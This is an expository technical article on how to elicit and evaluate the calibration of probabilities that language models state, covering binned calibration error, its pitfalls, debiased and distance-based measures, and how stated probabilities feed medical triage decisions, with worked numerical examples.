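# Calibration of verbalised probabilities from language models in high-stakes decision support

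## What a stated probability claims and how a decision uses it

A verbalised probability is a probability that a language model writes in its answer, either as a number ("85%") or as a phrase ("highly likely"). People ask language models about symptoms, treatments and other matters where a mistake can do serious harm, and a probability can help them decide how far to rely on the answer. It helps only if it is calibrated, which means that of the cases to which the model gives 80%, 80% turn out true. The risk calculators that doctors use raise the same problem, and some of the vocabulary for judging language models comes from work on those calculators.

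Suppose a man tells a chatbot about a sudden pain in his side. The model diagnoses a kidney stone and writes, "I am 85% sure of this diagnosis." It then adds, "There is a 10% chance you need emergency care." The 85% is an answer confidence, the stated probability that the model's own answer is correct. The 10% is an event probability, the stated probability that something is true of the world, in this case that the man needs emergency care.

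Scoring the two numbers requires different facts. To score the 85%, an evaluator has to establish the true diagnosis and judge whether "kidney stone" matches it. Scoring the 10% requires knowing whether the man needed emergency care, whatever the model called his illness. If another model answered "pulled muscle" for the same man, its answer might be marked differently, but the emergency outcome would be the same. An evaluator also can't calculate the 10% from the 85%, because the remaining 15% might consist of pulled muscles or of ruptured arteries, and a correctly diagnosed stone can itself be an emergency if the kidney behind it is infected. Answer confidence and event probability convert into each other only for a yes-or-no question, where 90% confidence in "no emergency" is a 10% probability of an emergency.

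The outcomes can be wrong or unclear too. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to two models, marked the answers automatically, and then checked by hand every answer marked wrong. This check, together with dropping one disputed question, raised measured accuracy for one of the models, DeepSeek Flash, from 86% to 91%. The check could hardly have lowered it, since nobody re-examined the answers marked right. When a correct answer with a high stated confidence is marked wrong, the model appears overconfident. For event probabilities, the outcome can also be hard to establish. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used 960 variants of written medical cases, and in 384 of them the physicians who set the reference answers were unsure whether the patient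 needed an emergency department at once.

### How researchers obtain the number

The simplest way to get a model's confidence in an answer is to ask for it in the same prompt as the answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) also tested asking for the confidence in a second turn of the same conversation, after the model had answered. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used two independent chat sessions. The first produced the answer, and the second received the question with that answer and rated how likely the answer was to be correct. This method was based on the observation that people often find others' errors more easily than their own.

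Event probabilities should also be elicited separately from the decision, because the decision could influence the estimate. To get a factual estimate without that influence, Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability that a patient needed emergency care in an isolated query that mentioned no costs or later action, and asked for the triage recommendation separately.

The choice of method changes the stated probability. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again in equivalent wording, the stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a cut-off of 80%. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, kept the answer the same and changed only its place in the conversation. Across six open-weight models, the stated confidence averaged 18 percentage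 points higher when the answer was in the model's own turn than when it was in the user's. This gives some support for using a fresh context, because a second round in the same conversation leaves the answer in the model's turn and so would not remove the effect.

A phrase such as "likely" needs a number before anyone can score it. Tian and colleagues took their numbers from a survey of 123 people on social media. They also tried giving each phrase the model's accuracy when it used that phrase on a separate set of questions. A number assigned this way reflects the model's past answers and may differ from what a patient understands by "likely".

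A token probability, unlike a stated probability, is the probability that the model's output layer gives to a piece of text, so it depends on wording. "Kidney stone", "renal stone" and "nephrolithiasis" make the same claim but compete for probability. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, gave this as a reason to ask for confidence in language. Token probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five open models on four sets of questions fixed and measured each answer's token probability in several contexts. It averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

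The term "P(True)" causes confusion because researchers use it for two different measures. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced it as the probability a model assigns to its own proposed answer being true. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measure this as the probability of the token "true". Meyer and colleagues use the same name for a number that the model writes in a second call, which makes it a verbalised probability.

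Researchers can also ignore the model's stated probability and ask the same question several times. If M repeated samples give answers Y₁ to Y_M, the agreement score for an answer Y is the share of samples that match it. This score measures how stable the answer is, but a model that has learned a falsehood can repeat it every time. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra samples agreed with the original answer in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

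### Calibration and discrimination

Stated probabilities are calibrated if, for every value p, the claim is true in a fraction p of the cases where the model states p. Discrimination is how well the probabilities rank true cases above false ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model can have either property without the other. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients need emergency care, and that three hypothetical models state the following probabilities.

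| Model | Stated event probability | Emergencies in each group | Calibrated | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% for all 1,000 | 100 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| B | 60% for 100 patients, 40% for 900 | 100 and 0 | No | 1.00 | 0.160 |
| C | 40% for 200 patients, 2.5% for 800 | 80 and 20 | Yes | 0.83 | 0.068 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help a doctor choose between patients. Model B separates patients who have an emergency from those who don't without error, but it is miscalibrated, since none of the patients to whom it gives 40% has an emergency.

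A reliability diagram shows this by plotting stated probability on the horizontal axis against observed frequency on the vertical axis, so that calibrated numbers fall on the diagonal. Model A has one point on the diagonal, while Model B has two points far from it, one at the bottom of the chart and one at the top. Binned calibration error, usually called expected calibration error (ECE), summarises the diagram as the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. A trustworthy curve requires a lot of data. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, a guide for people who build medical risk models, cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without.

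The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the kidney stone diagnosis is right, the 85% scores (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225. If it is wrong, the score is 0.7225. Lower is better, and honesty pays on average. Let q be the forecaster's true belief and p the number it states. The expected score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

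which is smallest when p equals q. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. The second term remains even for an honest forecaster, because some cases really are uncertain.

The Brier score therefore mixes calibration with how much the forecaster knows, and is easily mistaken for a measure of calibration alone. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models on 200 four-choice questions. Five of them did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. The paper also concludes that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the two models in question, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, both scored 0.103.

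Studies that use AUROC to compare stated confidence with other confidence signals have conflicting results. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, confidence stated with the answer reached 0.94 to 0.96, against 0.77 to 0.79 for agreement among samples, but these figures are rough because each model made only eight or nine errors. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, used harder multiple-choice questions and tested four models that answer without extended reasoning. Stated confidence reached only 0.51 to 0.68, while token probabilities reached 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later submit or withdraw its answer, so it may partly measure something other than correctness. One reason such comparisons disagree is that token probability varies with the text before the answer. In Kim and Kang's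 data, it averaged 0.57 or 0.76 depending on that text, while stated confidence averaged 0.70. I expect neither signal to be better in every setting.

### From a probability to a decision

The man with the pain in his side has to go to the emergency department or stay at home. Write p for the probability that he needs emergency care, c_FN for the cost of missing an emergency (a false negative) and c_FP for the cost of a needless referral (a false positive). Going costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, since it is a waste only if he did not need it. Staying costs p × c_FN. Going is at least as good when (1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN, which rearranges to

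p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. The model's 10% is just above it, so the man should go, although he is probably fine. If a missed emergency were only five times as bad, the threshold would be 1/6, or about 0.17, and he should stay at home. Neither calculation uses the 85%, however well calibrated it is.

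When the threshold for referral is 1/11, or about 9%, even a small error can change the decision. A model that writes only multiples of five has to report an 8% risk as 5% or 10%, and a patient would be sent to hospital at 10% but not at 8%. Larger errors do more harm. Models A and B from the table both refer all 1,000 patients, 900 of them needlessly, while model C refers 200 and misses 20 emergencies. If a needless referral counts as 1 and a missed emergency as 10, the errors total 900 for A and for B, and 320 for C. Because model B ranks the patients perfectly, moving its cut-off to 50% would bring its total to zero, but finding that cut-off would require past cases with known outcomes.

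Two British calculators of cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, had almost equal AUROCs in a study of two million patients, 0.771 and 0.776. Van Calster and colleagues report that at a treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. NICE Framingham overestimated risk, which the AUROCs did not show.

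*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* recounts that Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought the threshold into medicine in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. They wrote it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula, with B as the loss from a miss and H as the loss from a false alarm.

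Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) point out in *The threshold model revisited* that the probability and the costs must be independent of each other, a condition users tend to forget. If the definition of the disease already includes the outcome that treatment should prevent, the calculation counts that outcome twice. "Needs emergency care" looks vulnerable to this, because a physician who decides that a patient needed the emergency department has probably already weighed the harm of staying away, and the cost ratio then counts it again. The formula is still the natural starting point, but users have some reason to doubt its inputs.

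### Early work and what has changed

The term "verbalized probability" comes from Lin and colleagues, who in 2022 trained the language model GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. Each of their roughly 10,000 training examples paired an answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. On new questions with several correct answers, the stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.220, against 0.374 for token probabilities (lower is better). On multiplication and division, token probabilities did better, scoring 0.104 against 0.155. A year later, Tian and colleagues found that chat models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 could state their confidence when asked, without special training, and that it was typically better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated samples. But Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%,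 usually in multiples of five, and that accuracy was well below it.

Overconfidence has since shrunk in some models and persisted in others. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. On average, they stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, though most were underconfident on easy questions. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. Life tables give the true probability. Calibration error on this test averaged 0.037 for models marketed as reasoning models and 0.150 for ordinary chat models. Newer systems differ just as much. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude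 Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier of two conditions.

Developers can also train for calibration directly. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy rose slightly. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined a method that rewards correct answers and subtracts a Brier penalty for inaccurate confidence. They applied it to Qwen3-8B, a small open model whose stated confidence clustered at a few high values. Calibration error fell during training, but AUROC, which measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, did not rise. The model had redistributed its confidence among the same few values until the average matched its accuracy.

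## How binned calibration error is computed and when it misleads

Training could lower Qwen3-8B's calibration error without raising its AUROC because binned calibration error (ECE) compares averages. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated probability and compares, within each bin, the mean stated probability with the share of answers that were right. If bin b holds n_b of the N answers, with mean stated probability p̄_b and observed frequency ȳ_b, then

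ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |p̄_b − ȳ_b|.

For event probabilities the formula is the same, with ȳ_b as the share of patients in the bin who had the event.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states only three different probabilities, each of which gets its own bin.

| Stated probability | Answers | Right | Observed frequency | Stated minus observed | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
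| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | +0.10 | 0.060 |
| 85% | 30 | 24 | 80% | +0.05 | 0.015 |
| 60% | 10 | 7 | 70% | −0.10 | 0.010 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.085. The signed gap (mean stated probability minus overall accuracy) is 0.885 − 0.82 = 0.065. It is smaller because the underconfidence at 60% cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so it can't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) therefore reports signed gaps alongside ECE.

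Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.10. The bin with 60 answers and the bin with 10 both have this gap, and they count equally because the measure ignores how many answers a bin holds. Another variant takes the square root of the weighted average of the squared gaps, which gives 0.088 in the example. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this version with 20 bins. On the same bins, this version is never lower than ECE, so readers shouldn't compare values of one with values of the other.

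All these measures leave out answers without a readable confidence number, and those can be most of the answers. When *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reworded the prompt for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the share of answers with a usable confidence number fell to 0.2% on one of five question sets and stayed below 5% on two others.

### How the choice of bins changes the result

Most evaluators use equal-width bins, which cut the scale into intervals of the same length, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. The alternative is equal-count (or equal-mass) bins, which are made by sorting the answers by stated probability and cutting the list into groups of the same size. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) prefers equal-count bins because a good model rarely states less than 25% on a four-choice question, which leaves the lower equal-width bins empty or nearly empty.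 It sets the number of bins by a rule of thumb, log₂N + 1 rounded up, where N is the number of answers. This gives 11 bins for 1,000 answers.

Language models leave much of the probability scale unused. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to state their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and each model's three most common numbers accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers and was right on 79% of those. With ten equal-width bins, nearly all of a model's answers can fall into one or two bins. Round numbers such as 90% also fall on the boundaries between the usual bins, so the calibration error can depend on whether they are counted in the bin below or the bin above.

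The number of bins can greatly change the ECE, as an extreme case shows. Suppose that half the patients in a clinic are ill, and that a model gives every ill patient a 51% probability of illness and every well patient 49%. With ten equal-width bins, the two probabilities fall on either side of the edge at 50%. Nobody in the lower bin is ill and everybody in the upper bin is, so the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency is 0.49 in each bin, and the ECE is 0.49. With five equal-width bins, both probabilities fall in the bin from 40% to 60%. The mean stated probability in that bin is 50% and half the patients are ill, so the ECE is 0.

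A doctor can't judge from either value what the model is good for. It sorts every patient correctly at a decision threshold of 50% but refers everyone at a threshold of 9%. If it moved each stated probability by one percentage point, so that every patient got 50%, it would be perfectly calibrated under any choice of bins but as uninformative as model A.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the general form of this example, with probabilities just above and below one half. The binned error is zero when the number of bins is odd and almost one half when it is even. For 49% and 51%, this pattern holds up to 49 bins. Gopalan and Hu see the jump as a fault of ECE itself, since a negligible change in the stated probabilities can cause a large change in ECE. Some measures based on distances between distributions avoid this problem.

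The five-bin result is too low because opposite gaps cancel within a bin. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines the exact ECE by grouping cases by each stated value separately, and proves that with unlimited data the binned ECE is never larger than the exact ECE. It can be far smaller, so a low binned ECE doesn't establish that the exact ECE is low.

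Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that, for models that can output any number between 0 and 1, no method can give a useful upper limit on the exact ECE from a finite sample without further assumptions. Verbalised probabilities are easier to handle because a model writes so few different values that each can have its own bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) states that binning adds no error of its own if no bin contains more than one distinct value.

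Accuracy is still hard to estimate for confidence values that a model rarely gives. Dai and Wang found that on 1,000 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, GPT-5.2 used 23 different confidence values, three of which accounted for 83% of its answers. The other 20 accounted for 168 answers, or about eight each, which is too few to tell 70% accuracy from 90%.

For the same GPT-5.2 answers and stated probabilities, ECE was 0.082 with 10 equal-width bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20, but 0.051 with 10 equal-count bins. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) had language models label texts and state their confidence. In that study, equal-count bins instead raised ECE, from 0.073 to 0.123 for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 0.075 to 0.156 for Claude Sonnet 5.

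Repeated values could explain both results. GPT-5.2 stated 95 for 42% of its answers across Dai and Wang's three question sets. Ten equal-count bins would split those answers arbitrarily among several bins, and each small group would show some gap by chance, which raises ECE. Other equal-count bins have to mix different values, which lets gaps cancel and lowers ECE. Which effect is larger depends on the data and on how the evaluator handles ties.

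The choice of bins seems to affect comparisons between methods less than it affects the error values. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed one model's calibration error under five binning rules and got values from 0.133 to 0.156. Two ways of adjusting the confidence reduced the error under every rule, and the same one always did better, but the differences were large. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with an estimate read from the model's internal activity on 842 questions. With 10 bins, their errors were almost equal, at 0.033 and 0.034 respectively. With 15 bins, the errors were 0.037 and 0.050, which makes stated confidence look clearly better calibrated.

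### Calibration error that comes from small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero on a finite test. Suppose that a model states 90% for each of 100 answers, that each answer really has a 90% chance of being right, and that the evaluator divides them into four bins of 25. A bin would need 22.5 right answers to match the stated probability exactly. The nearest possible results are 22 and 23, so every bin has a gap of at least 0.02, and chance usually makes it larger. For a bin of n answers with true probability p, the expected gap is roughly

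√(2p(1 − p) / (πn)),

which comes to 0.048 here. The expected ECE is therefore about 0.05, although the true error is zero. Chance gaps don't cancel between bins, because the formula takes absolute values before adding them up.

With 400 answers in the same four bins, the expected value would fall to about 0.024. With the original 100 answers in ten bins of 10, it would rise to about 0.07. Using more bins therefore reduces cancellation but adds error from chance. Both effects raise ECE, which fits the rise from 0.082 to 0.102 for GPT-5.2.

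*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, October 2026) compares a model's ECE with the ECE it would have by chance if it were calibrated. The benchmark tests models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, on tasks such as setting the priority of a support ticket. It keeps each model's probabilities, replaces the real outcomes with random ones drawn from those probabilities, and calculates ECE again. The average over 200 such draws is the "null ECE". For a calibrated model, the ratio of real ECE to null ECE is about 1 on average, but can reach about 1.5 by chance.

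For the 100 answers in the table above, even a calibrated model would be expected to have an ECE of about 0.04 (the null ECE). The observed ECE of 0.085 is about twice that, so the model is probably miscalibrated.

In the main tests of 500 items per task, the null ECE, which is the ECE expected by chance from a perfectly calibrated model, ranged from 0.002 for models that were almost certain of their answers to 0.049 for models that spread their probability widely. Sharma and colleagues therefore never compare raw ECE between questions. The ratio of measured ECE to null ECE was above 1 for almost every model on almost every question. They also took token probabilities from two ordinary language models. For one of these, Gemma 4 31B, the ratio was 25.4 on ticket priority and 1.0 on the urgency of phishing emails. The method would work equally well for verbalised probabilities, since it needs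 only the stated numbers.

The ratio of ECE to its null value measures how far the error exceeds chance. An ECE of 0.01 has a ratio of 5 if the null value is 0.002, while an ECE of 0.049 has a ratio of 1 if the null value is 0.049. Judging the size of the error therefore also requires the raw ECE.

Debiased estimators subtract the part that comes from chance. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, point out that ordinary ECE overestimates the binned error by amounts that can differ between models, so it can put two models in the wrong order. The correction is simplest for squared gaps. On average, the squared gap in a bin is the true squared gap plus the variance of the observed frequency, so the evaluator estimates that variance and subtracts it:

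(p̄_b − ȳ_b)² − ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b) / (n_b − 1).

In the table above, the bin at 95% has a squared gap of 0.0100, which the correction reduces to 0.0078. The bin at 60% has the same squared gap but only ten answers, and its corrected value is −0.0133. A real squared error can't be negative, so this value means that chance alone could easily have produced the gap. The weighted average of the corrected values over the three bins is 0.0025. Its square root is 0.050, down from 0.088 before the correction.

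Ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, has no equally simple formula. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the procedure that Kumar and colleagues proposed. The evaluator adds random noise to each bin's observed frequency, with the variance expected for a bin of that size, and recalculates ECE many times. The average increase estimates the bias, and the evaluator subtracts it from the original ECE. Kumar and colleagues call this version a heuristic.

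The corrections seem to help. In *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020), a paper on medical predictions, debiased estimates came closer to the truth than ordinary ones on artificial data whose true error was zero. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that a test based on the uncorrected figure rejects well-calibrated models too often. *V-ECE* (2026) instead estimates the average absolute gap without bins, which requires knowing only where a model is overconfident and where it is underconfident. An evaluator can estimate those regions from one set of answers and measure the gaps on another, so that not every chance gap counts as error.

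Corrections cannot make up for having too few marked answers. Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* a limit on how precisely anyone can estimate calibration error from m marked answers when the model's error rate is ε. The uncertainty shrinks only with the cube root of m, so halving it takes eight times as many answers. Miscalibration becomes undetectable once m × ε, the expected number of wrong answers, falls to about 1, so accurate models are the hardest to check. Wang also finds that 23% of comparisons between pairs of frontier models are indistinguishable from noise, and that a widely cited ECE of 0.012 for an image classifier is too small for its test to have measured.

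### When all the errors go one way

The choice of bins stops mattering if a model is overconfident in every bin. All the gaps then have the same sign, so the absolute values change nothing, and the weighted sum reduces to

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × (p̄_b − ȳ_b) = p̄ − ȳ,

the mean stated probability minus the overall frequency. ECE then contains no more information than two averages.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026), for example, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, with a probability for each. They then had the model attempt the problems. They excluded 8 that had already been solved when the model gave its estimates and 5 with faulty wording. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87.

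| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The mean stated probability was 0.617, and the share of problems solved was 0.103. The expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.513 is the difference between them, apart from rounding, and merging the five bins into one would give the same figure. The maximum calibration error is 0.90, but it comes from a single problem. Without that problem, it would be 0.57.

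The AUROC was 0.714, so the model tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time could use that ranking despite the very high ECE. Subtracting 51 percentage points from every estimate would leave the ranking almost unchanged and reduce the ECE to about 0.05. That figure is optimistic because the correction comes from the same 87 problems, but it shows that most of the error was a constant overestimate.

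The model kept only problems it rated at 50% or higher, which may have added to the excess, because a list selected for high estimates tends to include many that are too high. The study also can't show how the model's lower estimates would have performed. The ranking is less certain than an AUROC with three decimals suggests, because it rests on nine successes. Khaitan and colleagues report that one argument solved two of these and another solved three.

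## Distances between stated probabilities and calibrated ones

An evaluator can measure how far a model is from perfect calibration without using bins, by comparing two joint distributions of stated probabilities and outcomes. The first is the observed distribution, which gives the share of cases with each combination of stated probability and outcome. The second keeps the same stated probabilities but assumes that outcomes occur at the stated rates, so that 49% of the patients given a 49% probability of illness turn out to be ill. If the two distributions are identical, the model is perfectly calibrated.

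Take again the model that gives 51% to every ill patient and 49% to every well one, in a clinic with 50 of each.

| Stated probability | Outcome | Real patients | Patients if outcomes followed the stated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | Well | 50 | 25.5 |
| 49% | Ill | 0 | 24.5 |
| 51% | Well | 0 | 24.5 |
| 51% | Ill | 50 | 25.5 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is the smallest share of cases that would have to change rows to turn one into the other. Here 49 of the 100 patients would have to move, so the distance is 0.49. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of rows. Here that set is the first and last rows, which together hold 100% of the real patients and 51% of the imagined ones.

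The exact ECE, calculated without bins, is also 0.49. Gopalan and Hu prove that the two values are always equal. If a share m of the cases has the stated probability v, and a fraction r of those cases turn out true, then the real and imagined distributions differ at v by m × |r − v|. Summing this over all stated probabilities gives the exact ECE.

The result explains why ECE jumps when the stated probabilities barely change. Total variation depends only on how many cases have to change rows, so 49% and 51% count as no more alike than 1% and 99%. If the model gave everyone 50%, the real and imagined distributions would both have 50 well and 50 ill patients at 50%, so the distance would fall from 0.49 to 0.

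### Counting how far the probabilities move

The earth mover's distance multiplies each share of cases by how far it moves. Changing a stated probability from 49% to 51% is a move of 0.02, and changing an outcome from well to ill is a move of 1. In the table, the stated probability has to move by 0.02 for 49% of the patients, so the distance between the real and imagined distributions is 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0098.

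Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, proposed a definition of how far a model is from being calibrated. Their distance to calibration is the smallest average change in the stated probabilities that would make the model perfectly calibrated:

dCE(p) = min over calibrated models q of the average of |p(x) − q(x)|,

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the two models state for patient x. In the example, giving everyone 50% makes the model calibrated and moves each probability by 0.01, so the distance is at most 0.01.

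The exact ECE is never smaller than this distance, because it is the average change made by one way of calibrating a model, which is to replace each stated probability with its observed frequency. In the example, this changes 49% to 0% and 51% to 100%, so every probability moves by 0.49, although 0.01 would be enough.

Smooth calibration error is a related measure that an evaluator can compute directly from the pairs. It gives each stated probability p a weight w(p) between −1 and 1, and looks for the weights that make the average of

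w(p) × (y − p)

as large as possible, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the weights can be anything in that range, the maximum is the exact ECE. For the clinic, a weight of +1 at 51% and −1 at 49% gives 0.49. Smooth calibration error allows only weights that change gradually: two stated probabilities that are 0.02 apart can have weights at most 0.02 apart. The maximum is then 0.245 × 0.02 = 0.0049.

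The weights change gradually, so a small change in the stated probabilities can change the smooth calibration error only slightly. Błasiok and colleagues show how to compute this error efficiently by linear programming, a method for finding the best values under linear constraints.

### What pairs of predictions and outcomes leave undetermined

The distance to calibration depends on information that the pairs of stated probabilities and outcomes don't contain. Whatever else distinguishes one patient from another determines which calibrated models are possible. Suppose, following a construction by Gopalan and Hu, that a model states 37.5% for 500 patients and 62.5% for another 500, and that 250 patients in each group are ill. If nothing distinguishes the patients within a group, the only calibrated model gives everyone 50%, and the distance is 0.125.

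Now suppose the symptoms do single out some patients. Of the 500 patients at 37.5%, 100 have a symptom that only ill people have, and of the 500 at 62.5%, 100 have a sign that rules the illness out. Another model could give 50% to these 200 patients and leave the other 800 unchanged. It would be calibrated, since 100 of the 200 are ill, as are 150 of the 400 at 37.5% and 250 of the 400 at 62.5%. It changes only a fifth of the probabilities, by 0.125 each, so the distance is at most 0.025. The two clinics produce the same pairs, so an evaluator who sees only the pairs can't tell a distance of 0.125 from one of 0.025, however many patients there are.

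Błasiok and colleagues therefore define a lower and an upper distance, the smallest and largest values that the true distance could have given the pairs. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, prove that the lower distance is exactly the earth mover's distance from the real joint distribution to the nearest calibrated one. The upper distance is the smallest average change for someone who can only relabel the stated values, for example by reading every 49% as 50%. The measures bound each other as follows, with smCE for smooth calibration error:

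½ × smCE ≤ lower distance ≤ 2 × smCE,

lower distance ≤ true distance ≤ upper distance ≤ 4 × √(lower distance).

The square root makes the last bound loose. A lower distance of 0.01 guarantees only that the true distance is at most 0.40, and guaranteeing at most 0.04 would require a lower distance of 0.0001. The two clinics show that no method based on the pairs can remove all of this looseness.

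The upper distance is hard to estimate for a different reason. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed for any estimate much tighter than the square-root bound grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of distinct stated values. This is a serious obstacle for a classifier that gives every patient a slightly different probability, but it hardly matters for language models like those Dai and Wang tested, which stated few distinct values.

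An evaluator who uses bins can still get a valid upper limit on the distance. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, the binned ECE plus the width of the widest bin is at least as large as the upper distance. For the clinic with stated probabilities of 49% and 51%, this sum is 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 with five equal-width bins, 0.49 + 0.10 = 0.59 with ten, and 0 + 0.02 = 0.02 with 49. All three are valid upper limits, so the evaluator can use the smallest, 0.02.

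Adding the bin width to the ECE also makes results with different numbers of bins easier to compare. GPT-5.2's ECE rose from 0.082 with 10 equal-width bins to 0.102 with 20, but the upper limit on its distance from calibration fell from 0.182 to 0.152, so the finer bins give a tighter limit. Błasiok and colleagues also recommend shifting all the bin edges by a random amount, so that the result doesn't depend on whether a common value falls on an edge.

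### A small distance with every decision wrong

Swapping the two numbers in the clinic gives every ill patient 49% and every well patient 51%. Giving everyone 50% would still move each probability by only 0.01, so the distance to calibration is again at most 0.01. But a doctor who treats patients at 50% or above would treat all the well patients and none of the ill ones. Gopalan and colleagues use a general form of this example, with probabilities just above and below one half.

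| Model | Stated for ill patients | Stated for well patients | Exact ECE | Distance to calibration | AUROC | Wrong decisions at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51% | 49% | 0.49 | At most 0.01 | 1 | 0 of 100 |
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 50 of 100 |
| Swapped | 49% | 51% | 0.51 | At most 0.01 | 0 | 100 of 100 |

Smooth calibration error is also nearly the same for the original model and the swapped one, at 0.0049 and 0.0051. Gopalan and colleagues give 0.01 for both, about twice the exact values, but their argument doesn't depend on this difference. The exact ECE is lowest for the constant model, while AUROC ranks all three models correctly.

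Few medical decisions have a threshold of 50%, but the same failure can happen at any threshold. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 patients need emergency care and the threshold for referral is again 1/11, or about 9.1%. A model states 8% for 500 patients, who include all 90 emergencies, and 10% for the other 500. Stating 9% for everyone would be calibrated, so the model's distance from calibration is at most 0.01. A doctor who follows the model sends home all 90 emergencies and refers 500 patients who don't need emergency care. If a needless referral again counts as 1 and a missed emergency as 10, the errors total 1,400. The total would have been 910 if the doctor had referred everyone and 900 if the doctor had referred nobody, so either choice would have been better than following the model.

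If a model is perfectly calibrated, taking its probabilities at face value works at least as well on average as any other way of using them to make decisions, however harmful each kind of error is. A small distance to calibration doesn't guarantee this, because a decision changes abruptly at the threshold. Smooth calibration error limits only the errors that can be detected using weights that change gradually with the stated probability.

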